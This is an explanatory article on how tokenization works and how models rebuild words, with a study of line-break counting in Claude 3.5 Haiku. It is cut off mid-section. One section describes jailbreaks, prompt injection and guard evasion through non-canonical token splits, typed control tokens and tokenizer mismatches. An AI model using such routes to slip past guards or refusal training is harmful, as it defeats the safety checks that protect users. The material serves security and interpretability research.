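# How tokenization shapes language model circuits and opens security weaknesses

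## What are tokens, and how can one text become different inputs?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. The network works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. It also turns the model's output numbers back into text. Each entry in the vocabulary is a token, which can be a word, a fragment of a word, a run of spaces or a few bytes. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 entries and found glitch tokens, which the model cannot handle reliably, in every one.

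Two research fields deal with the consequences of tokenization. Interpretability researchers examine trained models to find the parts that combine fragments into words, keep track of line breaks, or identify who is speaking in a conversation. Security researchers look for inputs that make a model or its safety filters misbehave, and many of these inputs exploit the difference between the text a person sees and the numbers a model receives. The mechanisms found so far explain some of these attacks better than others.

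### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. Translation models then had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words, with no entry for a rare name or a new German compound. A model with word fragments in its vocabulary can build any word from them.

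The tokenizer learns its vocabulary from a body of text before model training begins. It starts with single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Each join is a merge rule, and the order of the rules matters. *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, from Hugging Face's course, works through a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 times), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The most frequent pair is u, g, with 20 occurrences, so the first rule joins it into "ug". The second rule joins u and n, which occur together 16 times, into "un". The third joins h and "ug", with 15 occurrences, into "hug".

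If training stops there, the vocabulary has ten entries, numbered from 0 in this order: b, g, h, n, p, s, u, "ug", "un" and "hug". To encode the word "hug", the tokenizer splits it into h, u, g and applies the rules in the order it learned them. The first rule turns the three letters into h and "ug", the second does not apply, and the third produces "hug". The model receives the single number 9. The word "bug" never occurred in the corpus, but the same rules turn it into b and "ug", or 0 and 7. The word "hugs" becomes "hug" and s, or 9 and 5.

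Real tokenizers usually start from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so that no character is unknown. They also split the text into words before merging, so that merges do not cross word boundaries. The space before a word is usually part of that word's token, so "cat" at the start of a text and "cat" in the middle of a sentence can be different tokens.

### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

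The procedure involves no chance, so a given text always yields the same tokens. This sequence is the text's canonical tokenization. Any other sequence of tokens that decodes to the same text is non-canonical. A word of three letters has two gaps between its letters, and each gap can hold a cut or not, which makes four possible splits:

| Split of "hug" | Token numbers in the toy vocabulary |
|---|---|
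| hug | 9 (canonical) |
| h + ug | 2, 7 |
| hu + g | unavailable, since the vocabulary has no "hu" |
| h + u + g | 2, 6, 1 |

A string of *n* characters can be split in 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways if the vocabulary contains every substring. Real vocabularies lack most long substrings, but the number of possible splits still grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 10<sup>267</sup> tokenizations of its own abstract under the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

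A token sequence is canonical only if decoding it to text and encoding that text again returns the same tokens, a test given by Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. Text, by contrast, is always unchanged after being encoded and decoded. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "the" is token 1169. The sequence 400, 68 stands for "th" and "e" and also decodes to "the", but encoding that text again gives 1169, so the sequence is not canonical. A vocabulary can also have two numbers for the same string. In Gemma 2, an open Google model, both 330 and 235317 decode to the letter q (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*).

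All these sequences are the same text to a person but different inputs to the model. If the model's developers used an ordinary deterministic tokenizer, it was trained only on the canonical sequence. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three open instruction-tuned models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 20 benchmarks. When the questions were split at random into finer pieces than the tokenizer would have produced, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7 percent and OLMo 2 kept 73.1 percent. When every character became its own token, the figures fell to 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent. The models recover most of the meaning from splits they were not trained on, but the loss in performance depends heavily on the model.

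When models write, they mostly use the canonical form. Geh and colleagues found that Llama 2 puts nearly all of its probability for the word "Tokens" on the canonical "Tok" and "ens", and spreads the rest over 51 alternatives. One exception is "tongueless" after a space. An earlier Gemma model's tokenizer splits it into three fragments, but the model gives slightly more probability to the natural division into "tongue" and "less" (0.518 against 0.474).

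### WordPiece and Unigram

Some widely used models, including some that people build classifiers on, rely on two other algorithms. One is WordPiece, which Google developed for BERT. It discards the merge rules after training and keeps only the vocabulary. To encode a word, it finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, cuts there, and repeats the process on the rest (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). Every piece after the first begins with "##", so "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son". If nothing matches at any step, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token, and the model receives no information about its spelling.

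BPE often splits text differently from longest-match tokenization. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Thing" as "T" and "hing", although its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing", because the merge rules that build "hing" come earlier in its list. The same vocabulary can therefore give different canonical splits under different algorithms. In an example from Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, longest match splits "hugs" into "hug" and "s", while merge rules split it into "hu" and "gs".

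*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) proposed Unigram, which instead starts with a large vocabulary and repeatedly removes the entries whose loss would do the least damage. Each remaining token has a probability, and the tokenizer chooses the split whose token probabilities have the highest product. Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* applies this to the five-word corpus, with a starting vocabulary that contains every substring of "hug", so all four splits of the word are available. The whole word has probability 15/210, or about 0.071. "Hu" with "g" and "h" with "ug" each have a probability of about 0.0068, and the three separate letters about 0.0012, so the tokenizer keeps the word whole. Kudo's purpose was to use the less probable splits as well. During training, he fed a translation model varying splits of the same sentence as a kind of noise, which made its translations more robust.

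### Control tokens and chat templates

Developers use control tokens, also called special tokens, to mark where each message in a conversation ends and who wrote it. These tokens are vocabulary entries reserved for marking structure. A chat template is the fixed pattern of control tokens and text that software wraps around a conversation before the model processes it. The template assigns each stretch of text a role, meaning its source: the system (usually the developer of an application), the user, the assistant (the model itself), the model's own reasoning, or a tool such as a search engine.

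The toy vocabulary can show the result. Add four control tokens: 10 opens a system message, 11 opens a user message, 12 opens an assistant message and 13 closes any message. Let the system message be "hugs" and the user message "bug". The template turns the two messages into one flat sequence:

10, 9, 5, 13, 11, 0, 7, 13, 12

The last number marks the start of the assistant's message, and the model answers by continuing the sequence. The model receives no separate record of who wrote what. Number 11 enters the network in the same way as number 9, and it marks the words as the user's only because the model learned in training to treat it that way.

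Templates vary, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that even two models descended from the same base model can use different control tokens. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) counted four control tokens in the template of Llama 3.1 8B and thirteen in that of Gemma 4 31B. OpenAI's software package for its open-weight models distinguishes system from developer messages, but it too renders the conversation into a single list of tokens.

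### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first uses each token number to select one row from a table of learned vectors, and that vector is the token's embedding. In the toy vocabulary, number 9 selects one row and the sequence 2, 7 selects two others. The lookup doesn't relate these rows to each other, so if the model treats both inputs as the word "hug", it learned to do so in training.

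The model then passes the vector at each position through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns positive weights that sum to one to that position and every earlier one. It then takes a weighted average of information from those positions and adds it to the residual stream. Because heads can't use information from later positions, a model can first combine all the fragments of a word at the position of the last one.

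MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers each contain thousands of neurons and work on one position at a time. When the vector at that position matches a neuron's learned pattern, the neuron responds strongly and adds its own vector to the residual stream. Much of a model's information about particular words and names seems to be stored in these layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

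Researchers call all the intermediate values activations. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to one recognisable property of the input, such as "this is French" or "a line is about to end". A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations. The most common form computes σ(**w**·**x** + *b*), where **x** is the activation vector, **w** and *b* are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. A successful probe shows that the information it detects is present at that point, but not whether the model uses it.

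Activation patching addresses that gap by copying one internal value from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another and measuring how the output changes. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is" and 0 after "The capital of Italy is". Copying one attention head's output from the France run into the Italy run raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.6. That restores three quarters (0.6/0.8) of the difference, which is good evidence that the head carries information about the country. A circuit is a set of attention heads and neurons that such interventions have shown to carry out a particular computation.

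If a circuit is responsible for an attack's success, changing the circuit's activity during the attack should change whether the attack succeeds. Until researchers have tested this, the link between the attack and a circuit that seems relevant is a conjecture.

### Three attacks, and who can choose the tokens

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get past that training. In prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by placing instructions in material that the model will process on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The model then follows those instructions as though they came from somebody entitled to give them. Guard evasion is an attempt to get harmful text past a guard, which is a separate classifier that judges whether text is harmful before an application acts on it. An attacker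 may need to combine two of these attacks, since a request that gets past the guard achieves little if the model then refuses it.

An attacker can choose how a text is split only if they can submit token numbers rather than text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can feed it any sequence of token numbers, including every non-canonical split. Customers of a hosted service that accepts token numbers can do the same. A service that accepts only text encodes it with its own tokenizer, which produces the canonical split. Geh and colleagues acknowledge in *Adversarial Tokenization* that such services block their attacks, which re-split a request without changing a letter.

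An attacker who writes a malicious web page usually controls only its text, because the application that fetches the page also runs the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can choose the text of a message or document but not its token numbers. The prompt-injection experiment in *Adversarial Tokenization* instead lets the attacker choose how the added text is split, which few real attackers of this kind could do.

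Someone who controls only the text still has considerable influence over the tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "the" as 1169 and "thx" as 400, 87, so changing one letter replaces the whole input. An attacker can add spaces, misspell words or append odd strings and know exactly which tokens will result, because the tokenizers of open models are public. With many tokenizers, typing the written form of a control token produces that control token. Some guards share a tokenizer with the model they protect, as Meta's Llama Guard does with Llama 3. When the tokenizers differ, the guard and the model receive different inputs from the same message.

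The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but studies define success differently. Yang and colleagues count an injection as successful if the output contains the string the attacker requested. Geh and colleagues also require that the output contain no phrase from a list of typical refusals. They acknowledge that this test misses some cases, because models often misspell or censor the offensive words the attacker requested. For guards, they report a bypass rate, the share of harmful requests that the guard classifies as safe. For jailbreaks, they score each answer from 0 to 1 on how relevant and free of refusal it is, so an average score of 0.4 does not mean that 40 percent of attempts succeeded.

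Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how many tries it gets. If attempts are independent, an attack that works one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance of working at least once in ten tries, so the success rate per request can be much higher than the rate per attempt. Both rates need a comparison with the same requests in their ordinary form, because models comply with some undisguised harmful requests and guards let some through.

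## How do models rebuild words from fragments?

The Llama 2 tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model has to work out the word from an arbitrary sequence (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). Researchers call this process detokenization, and it takes place mostly in early layers. Attention heads carry information from the earlier fragments to the position of the last one, and an MLP layer then combines it with the last fragment. When this works, the resulting vector has nearly the same effect as a single token for the whole word.

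### Whole words at the last fragment

The term dates from 2022, when interpretability researchers found early-layer neurons that respond to the last token of a longer unit, such as "ing" when it completes "Trending". They reported individual examples, and later studies looked for the same behaviour in words generally.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at a given position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers. It also fell at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other positions. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model overwrites the fragments with a representation of the whole. They then used the drop to search for sequences that the model represents as units. In 500 Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 such sequences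 for Llama 2, of which 44.9 percent were multi-token words or names. But the search recovered fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in those articles, so it is a poor way to list the words a model represents as units.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B, split them into fragments, and checked which vocabulary entry's embedding was closest to the vector at the last fragment. Around layer 15, the closest entry was the original word more than 80 percent of the time, and for 93.2 percent of the words, the original was closest in at least one layer. When the words were misspelled, the vector matched the correctly spelled word in about 40 percent of cases at best.

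Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last fragment and inserted it into a new prompt, in place of a word the model was told to repeat. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word in 64 percent of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6 percent of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may not represent those words as units, or the method may fail to extract their representations.

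Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found part of the explanation without running a model at all. GPT-2 adds a position vector **p** to each token's embedding **e** before the first layer. Leaving out scaling and bias terms, a first-layer attention head scores the link between the current position *i* and an earlier position *j* as

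(**e**<sub>*i*</sub> + **p**<sub>*i*</sub>) **W** (**e**<sub>*j*</sub> + **p**<sub>*j*</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

where **W** is a matrix of the head's learned weights. Multiplying this out gives a term **e**<sub>*i*</sub>**We**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>T</sup> that depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for every pair in the vocabulary. In head 7, the token with the strongest link to "iens" is "sap" after a space, as in "sapiens", and the runner-up is "Al", as in "Aliens". The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens. The head therefore tends to draw information from a close neighbour that often forms a word or name with the current token. Most single-token words also have close neighbours that they don't need to merge with, and Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model avoids merging them.

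### How good is a rebuilt word?

None of these studies isolated the parts of the model that make a rebuilt word succeed or fail. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, did this for Llama 2 7B, using words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. They ran each word once as a single token and once as an artificial split, then compared the two vectors late in the network. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity

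canonicity = **a**·**b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where **a** is the vector at the last fragment of the split word and **b** is the vector for the single token. They take both from the output of layer 30. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31, and the last one reshapes the vector to predict the next token. A canonicity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

The word "advanced" shows what a low value means in practice. When the model receives "ad" and "vanced", its predictions for the next token are almost the same as for the whole word, and include "technology". When it receives "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A person would probably consider "advance" and "d" the more sensible division, but the model handles it worse. Busigin and Pinter give similar examples, chosen from the words whose splits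 differ most:

| Word | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 |
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 |

Canonicity also correlates with the model's behaviour across the whole set of words. The most probable next token was the same as for the whole word 78 percent of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth. The measure assumes that the model's vector for the single token is the right target. A split word could in principle lead to sensible behaviour through a different vector, and canonicity would count that as a partial failure.

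### Separating attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find the components responsible. They applied it to pairs of split words that share one fragment, with one successful split and one failed split in each pair.

In pairs with a shared ending, only the first fragment differs. For example, the model rebuilds "po" + "or" well (canonicity 0.91) but "err" + "or" badly (0.48). The second position starts with the same embedding for "or" in both runs. Any later difference at that position must come from the first fragment, which can affect it only through attention.

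The researchers copied the output of layer 1's attention at the second position from the successful run into the failed one. They then measured how close the failed run's final vector came to the successful word (in this example, how close "err" + "or" came to "poor"). Over all 6,409 pairs, the patch raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits themselves reached 0.91, so the patch closed 53 percent of the gap. Patches at layer 0 had no effect, and attention patches at later layers did little. Copying the same activation from an unrelated word closed only 8 percent of the gap.

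Some pairs share a first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). If attention passes on information about that fragment, copying its output from one run to the other should change almost nothing, because the fragment is the same in both. Across 6,254 pairs, copying the attention output closed 1 percent of the gap. Copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53 percent, compared with 12 percent when the MLP output came from an unrelated word. So attention supplies information about the first fragment, and the MLP's processing of the last fragment largely determines whether the two become a word.

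The patches changed the model's predictions as well as its vectors. When the words shared an ending, the model's top prediction matched its prediction for the successful word in 3.5 percent of cases before the attention patch and 27.6 percent after it. When they shared a beginning, the MLP patch raised the match rate from 1.9 to 26.8 percent.

Three of the layer's 32 attention heads account for most of the attention effect. Head 27 alone closes 17 percent of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together close 7 percent. Patching all three closes 39 percent, more than the sum of the separate effects, so they seem to work jointly. Their output is only weakly aligned with the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. The heads add a small signal that depends on the first fragment, not a finished word, and the MLP needs that signal to produce the right result.

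Early attention heads also move information between separate words, so Busigin and Pinter tested whether the same patch would work on any two tokens. They used 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, paired like "the cat" and "a cat". A two-word sequence has no single-token form, so they needed a slightly different measure. On that measure, the attention patch closed 50.8 percent of the gap for split words and 6.2 percent for two-word sequences.

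### Longer words and other models

Words with more fragments need more layers, but not many more. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire vector at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where this closed 80 percent of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, that was layer 2 for words of two fragments, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

Fragments in the middle of a word help pass information along. The researchers compared pairs of words such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". The middle fragments are identical, so any difference in the vectors at their positions must have come from the first fragment. When the researchers replaced the middle vectors of a successful word with those from its failed partner, canonicity at the last position fell. The largest drop was 9 percent for words of three fragments and 21 percent for words of five. Each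 middle position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it.

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) describe a related pattern in which models rebuild larger pieces of a word before the whole word. The researchers use this pattern to choose new vocabulary entries for languages whose words a tokenizer splits too finely. These entries let a model represent the same text with fewer tokens. The reduction is greatest for languages with little training data and non-Latin scripts.

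When Kaplan and colleagues artificially split single-token words, Llama 2's vectors matched the original words with high accuracy only from about layer 8. Patching suggests the process is largely complete by layer 2 because it tests when the vector holds enough information to determine the outcome after the remaining layers process it. Kaplan and colleagues measured when the vector resembled the word's embedding, which can happen several layers later.

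Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, which come from eight families and have between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers varied with the models' positional encoding, the method by which a model represents the order of tokens. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Llama uses, rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the result depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The table gives the layer at which the patch first closed 80 percent of the gap:

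| Positional encoding | Models | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Model size does not explain the difference. Pythia 410M, a small RoPE model, reaches the threshold for two fragments at layer 3, while OPT 6.7B, which has learned positions, reaches it at layer 10. Training data and the tokenizer don't explain it either, since GPT-J and GPT-Neo share both, yet GPT-J reaches the threshold at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suggest that with relative positions a head can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first work out which tokens are adjacent. They have not tested this explanation, and the evidence is a correlation across twelve cases, drawn from existing models that differ in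 several ways at once.

The table also shows that the two larger GPT-2 models Busigin and Pinter tested don't rebuild two-fragment words until layer 7. The link that Kamoda and colleagues found between "sap" and "iens" in the weights of GPT-2's first layer is therefore probably only the beginning of the process in GPT-2 models.

### Does the MLP look words up?

Earlier research on factual knowledge described MLP layers as a kind of memory, in which a matching input retrieves a stored vector. Kaplan and colleagues extend this idea to words, proposing that the model gathers a word's fragments at the position of the last one and then retrieves the word from an "inner lexicon" in its MLP layers.

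Their main evidence is a deletion experiment. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and found MLP outputs that resembled the whole word in about 5 percent of layers. Removing those outputs reduced the share of words they could recover from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. The method itself partly produces this result, because they used resemblance to the word's embedding both to choose which outputs to remove and to decide whether a word had been recovered.

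A second experiment avoids that problem by measuring the model's answers. The researchers asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two, and it was right 88 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 74 percent when they removed random MLP outputs, and to 41 percent when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name. The model needs these outputs, but the experiment doesn't show whether it retrieves them from storage or computes them by a more general rule.

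Busigin and Pinter conclude that layer 1's MLP transforms its input continuously rather than performing retrieval. They multiplied the MLP's output at the last fragment by factors between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined, with no threshold or step.

The smooth curve does not establish this conclusion, because if the MLP did retrieve a stored vector for "poor", halving that vector would probably also change the final result gradually. A more direct test would vary the MLP's input, for example by blending the signals from "po" and "err" in different proportions, and check whether the output shifts gradually or jumps from one word to the other.

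The two positions are also closer than they first appear. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. They explicitly distinguish it from a key-value dictionary, the kind of retrieval that Busigin and Pinter reject. The two positions still differ on how much information about individual words the MLP stores.

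The model probably stores a good deal about particular words. Kaplan and colleagues built nonwords by shuffling the fragments of real words, then trained a simple classifier to tell the nonwords from real words. It was 89 percent accurate using the vector at the last fragment, but only 61 percent accurate using the one at the second-to-last. A general rule for joining fragments would not by itself reveal which combinations are real words, so the model must have learned something about particular combinations. Many neurons could hold that knowledge in overlapping patterns, with each neuron responding more or less strongly to a given word, which would also produce smooth changes.

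### How well do models cope with unusual splits?

Detokenization may explain why models keep most of their performance on splits they never saw in training. Zheng and colleagues reported average results for random splits, but the losses varied widely between tasks. Qwen 2.5 lost only 1.8 percentage points on a set of hard school science questions but 16.8 points on Winograd, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

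An unusual split even helps on some tasks. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping from the right gives "1", "000" and "000", which puts thousands and millions in consistent places. This change alone raised accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Splitting text into single characters raised accuracy on counting letters from 66.5 to 73.5 percent, and on choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6 to 82.9 percent.

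A model can recognise a split word without being able to respond to it sensibly. Zheng and colleagues gave questions split into single characters to base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. The answers were garbled, with phrases such as "I aam glade tio hear". Yet when asked to repeat a split word, the base version of Llama 3.1 succeeded 90.8 percent of the time, almost as often as the chat version (92.0 percent).

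In another test, the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split unusually. Both versions performed close to chance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the word but treat an unusual split as a typing error. A base model continues in the same apparently careless style, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question looks.

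English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models in 27 languages. Random splits reduced performance by an average of 23.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3 8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Performance fell more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when they used only non-canonical splits with about as many tokens as the canonical one, so longer input was not the main cause.

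Training on varied splits can make a model more tolerant of different splits, but the results are mixed. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. After they trained it on canonical splits, random splits reduced its accuracy by 29.8 percent. Training on enough variation (10,000 examples with ten splits of each) made accuracy almost constant across splits, with no extra computation when the model is in use.

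Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3 8B on only 1,116 examples, all in English, with up to 30 splits of each. Accuracy improved in every language tested, from 78.3 to 81.8 percent on canonical splits and from 71.8 to 74.8 percent on random ones. But the relative loss from random splits barely changed, at 8.5 percent before training and 8.6 percent after. The model improved at the task without becoming less sensitive to tokenization, although Ghosh and Jyothi present the training as a remedy for that sensitivity.

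### Does tolerance depend on detokenization?

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split questions into single characters and counted how many of the original tokens they could read from the vectors inside three chat models. At the best layer, they could read between 51 and 97 percent of the tokens, depending on the model and the question set.

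They then removed the component of each vector that pointed towards the rebuilt word. Doing this from the early layers onward greatly reduced the models' accuracy, while starting in later layers had little effect. In a separate experiment, they prevented characters of the same original token from attending to each other. Blocking this attention in the first five layers reduced the number of words they could recover, and blocking it from the early layers onward also lowered accuracy. These results are good evidence that models answer such questions at least partly by rebuilding the words.

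However, the number of recoverable words does not predict how much accuracy different models lose. On an easy set of science questions, Qwen 2.5 7B had a recovery score of 53.8 percent and lost 2.3 points of accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B had a higher recovery score of 69.9 percent but lost 35.8 points. Within a family, larger models recover more words in early layers and lose less accuracy. On the same questions, Qwen 2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 6.7 points with 3 billion.

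### Is there a dedicated circuit?

The interventions on the three heads and the MLP in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B are enough to call them part of a circuit for rebuilding English words from two fragments. The description is still coarse because Busigin and Pinter did not trace individual neurons in the MLP. Each of their main patches also closed only a little over half of the gap. Disabling the MLP in layer 0 did about as much damage as disabling the one in layer 1, so earlier processing matters too.

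Calling these heads "dedicated" to rebuilding words is harder to justify, because they may help to combine familiar sequences of any kind. The attention patch had about eight times as much effect on split words as on ordinary pairs of words, which shows that the heads are much more involved in combining tokens that belong together. But ordinary pairs like "the cat" do not form a unit with its own meaning, as "Star Wars" does, so the comparison does not rule out a role in combining names and phrases. Feucht and colleagues found the same loss of token information at the end of names as at the end of words.

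The method also excludes the words for which detokenization matters most. Rare words, technical terms and many names never occur as single tokens, so they have no whole-word vector for calculating canonicity. Kaplan and colleagues showed that Llama 2 can rebuild many such words, but they did not show that it uses these three heads to do so.

Yang, Yang and colleagues studied tolerance in different models, newer ones from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and did not identify the heads or neurons involved. Disabling the corresponding heads in one of those models and measuring its performance on unusual splits would connect the two lines of research. It would also be a first step toward testing whether detokenization contributes to the safety failures that such splits can cause.

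## What structure do models devote to line breaks and punctuation?

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width, so a model that continues such a text has to work out where each line should end. As with spelling, a token's ID does not show which characters the token contains, or how many, so the model has to learn token lengths in training. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic, from the token embeddings to the decision to break the line.

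### "Aluminum" and "tin"

The main example is a passage about chemical elements with a limit of 50 characters per line. It starts with two complete lines of 49 and 47 characters. The third line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42 characters and leaves room for 8. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 9 characters including the space before it, so the correct prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 characters, so the model should write it on the same line.

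The passage never states the limit, but its first line shows that at least 49 characters fit. The next word, "the", would have brought that line to 53, so the limit can't be more than 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how closely Haiku follows this reasoning, or how it combines evidence from several lines. But when they wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

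### Counting the characters

Haiku's embeddings contain information about the length of each token. Attention heads in layer 0 use this to estimate the position in the line. For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends only to the previous newline, which serves as an attention sink. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, until the newline is out of its range.

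What a head writes to the residual stream depends on how much it still attends to the newline. Suppose a head attends to the newline for 5 tokens and can then cover 10 more. Tokens average about 4 characters, so the head estimates about 20 characters while it attends to the newline and about 60 once the newline is out of range. It adjusts this estimate when recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different points, and the sum of their outputs gives a more precise estimate than any single head. Five heads in layer 0 together account for 93 percent of the variance in the true character count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97 percent.

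The count is still approximate. Probes trained on the activations after layer 1 had a typical error of 5 characters, although the outcome in the "aluminum" example depends on a single character.

To see how the model represents the count, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each value from 1 to 150. The 150 average vectors lie along a twisting curve, and a six-dimensional subspace captures 95 percent of their variance. Bending through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while all the vectors stay about the same length. On a straight line, either the high counts would need very long vectors or the gaps between neighbours would be very small. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

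The researchers found this curve indirectly, through dictionary learning. In this method, a second network learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, the dictionary. Their dictionary had 10 million features, and ten of them tracked the character count. Each is active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Together the ten features trace out the curve.

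### Estimating the room left

Newline tokens carry a similar curve for the width of the line they end. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. A circle gives a simplified picture of how they do it. Place the count *i* at the angle *i*θ and the width *k* at the angle *k*θ, with θ small enough that the numbers do not wrap around. The head's learned weights rotate the count by a further angle εθ before comparing the two. The dot product that determines attention is then

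cos((*i* + ε − *k*)θ)

This is largest when *k* − *i* = ε, so the head attends most strongly to the newline when exactly ε characters are left, whatever the line width. If the model stored each count as a single number, the same operation would multiply *i* by *k*, and the product would keep growing as the line got longer, with no peak near the end.

A single boundary head can produce nearly the same output at two different distances. For example, one head's output barely differs between 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku therefore sums the outputs of about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, which separates all the distances that matter.

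In the last step, the model compares the room left on the line with the length of the next word. Late in the network, these two quantities vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. In tests on real text, such a boundary correctly ranked 91 percent of pairs in which one position was followed by a line break and the other was not. Some errors occur because Haiku predicts a different word from the one that follows.

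In the "aluminum" example, a feature for the next word and a feature for the approaching end of the line both feed a third feature, which makes a newline more probable and "aluminum" less probable. Haiku seems to check only its most likely next word. It does not move probability to the newline from every word that would be too long.

### Testing whether the model uses the count

The researchers first deleted the count subspace from one early layer and measured how much worse Haiku became at predicting the next token. Its predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also deleted random subspaces of the same size.

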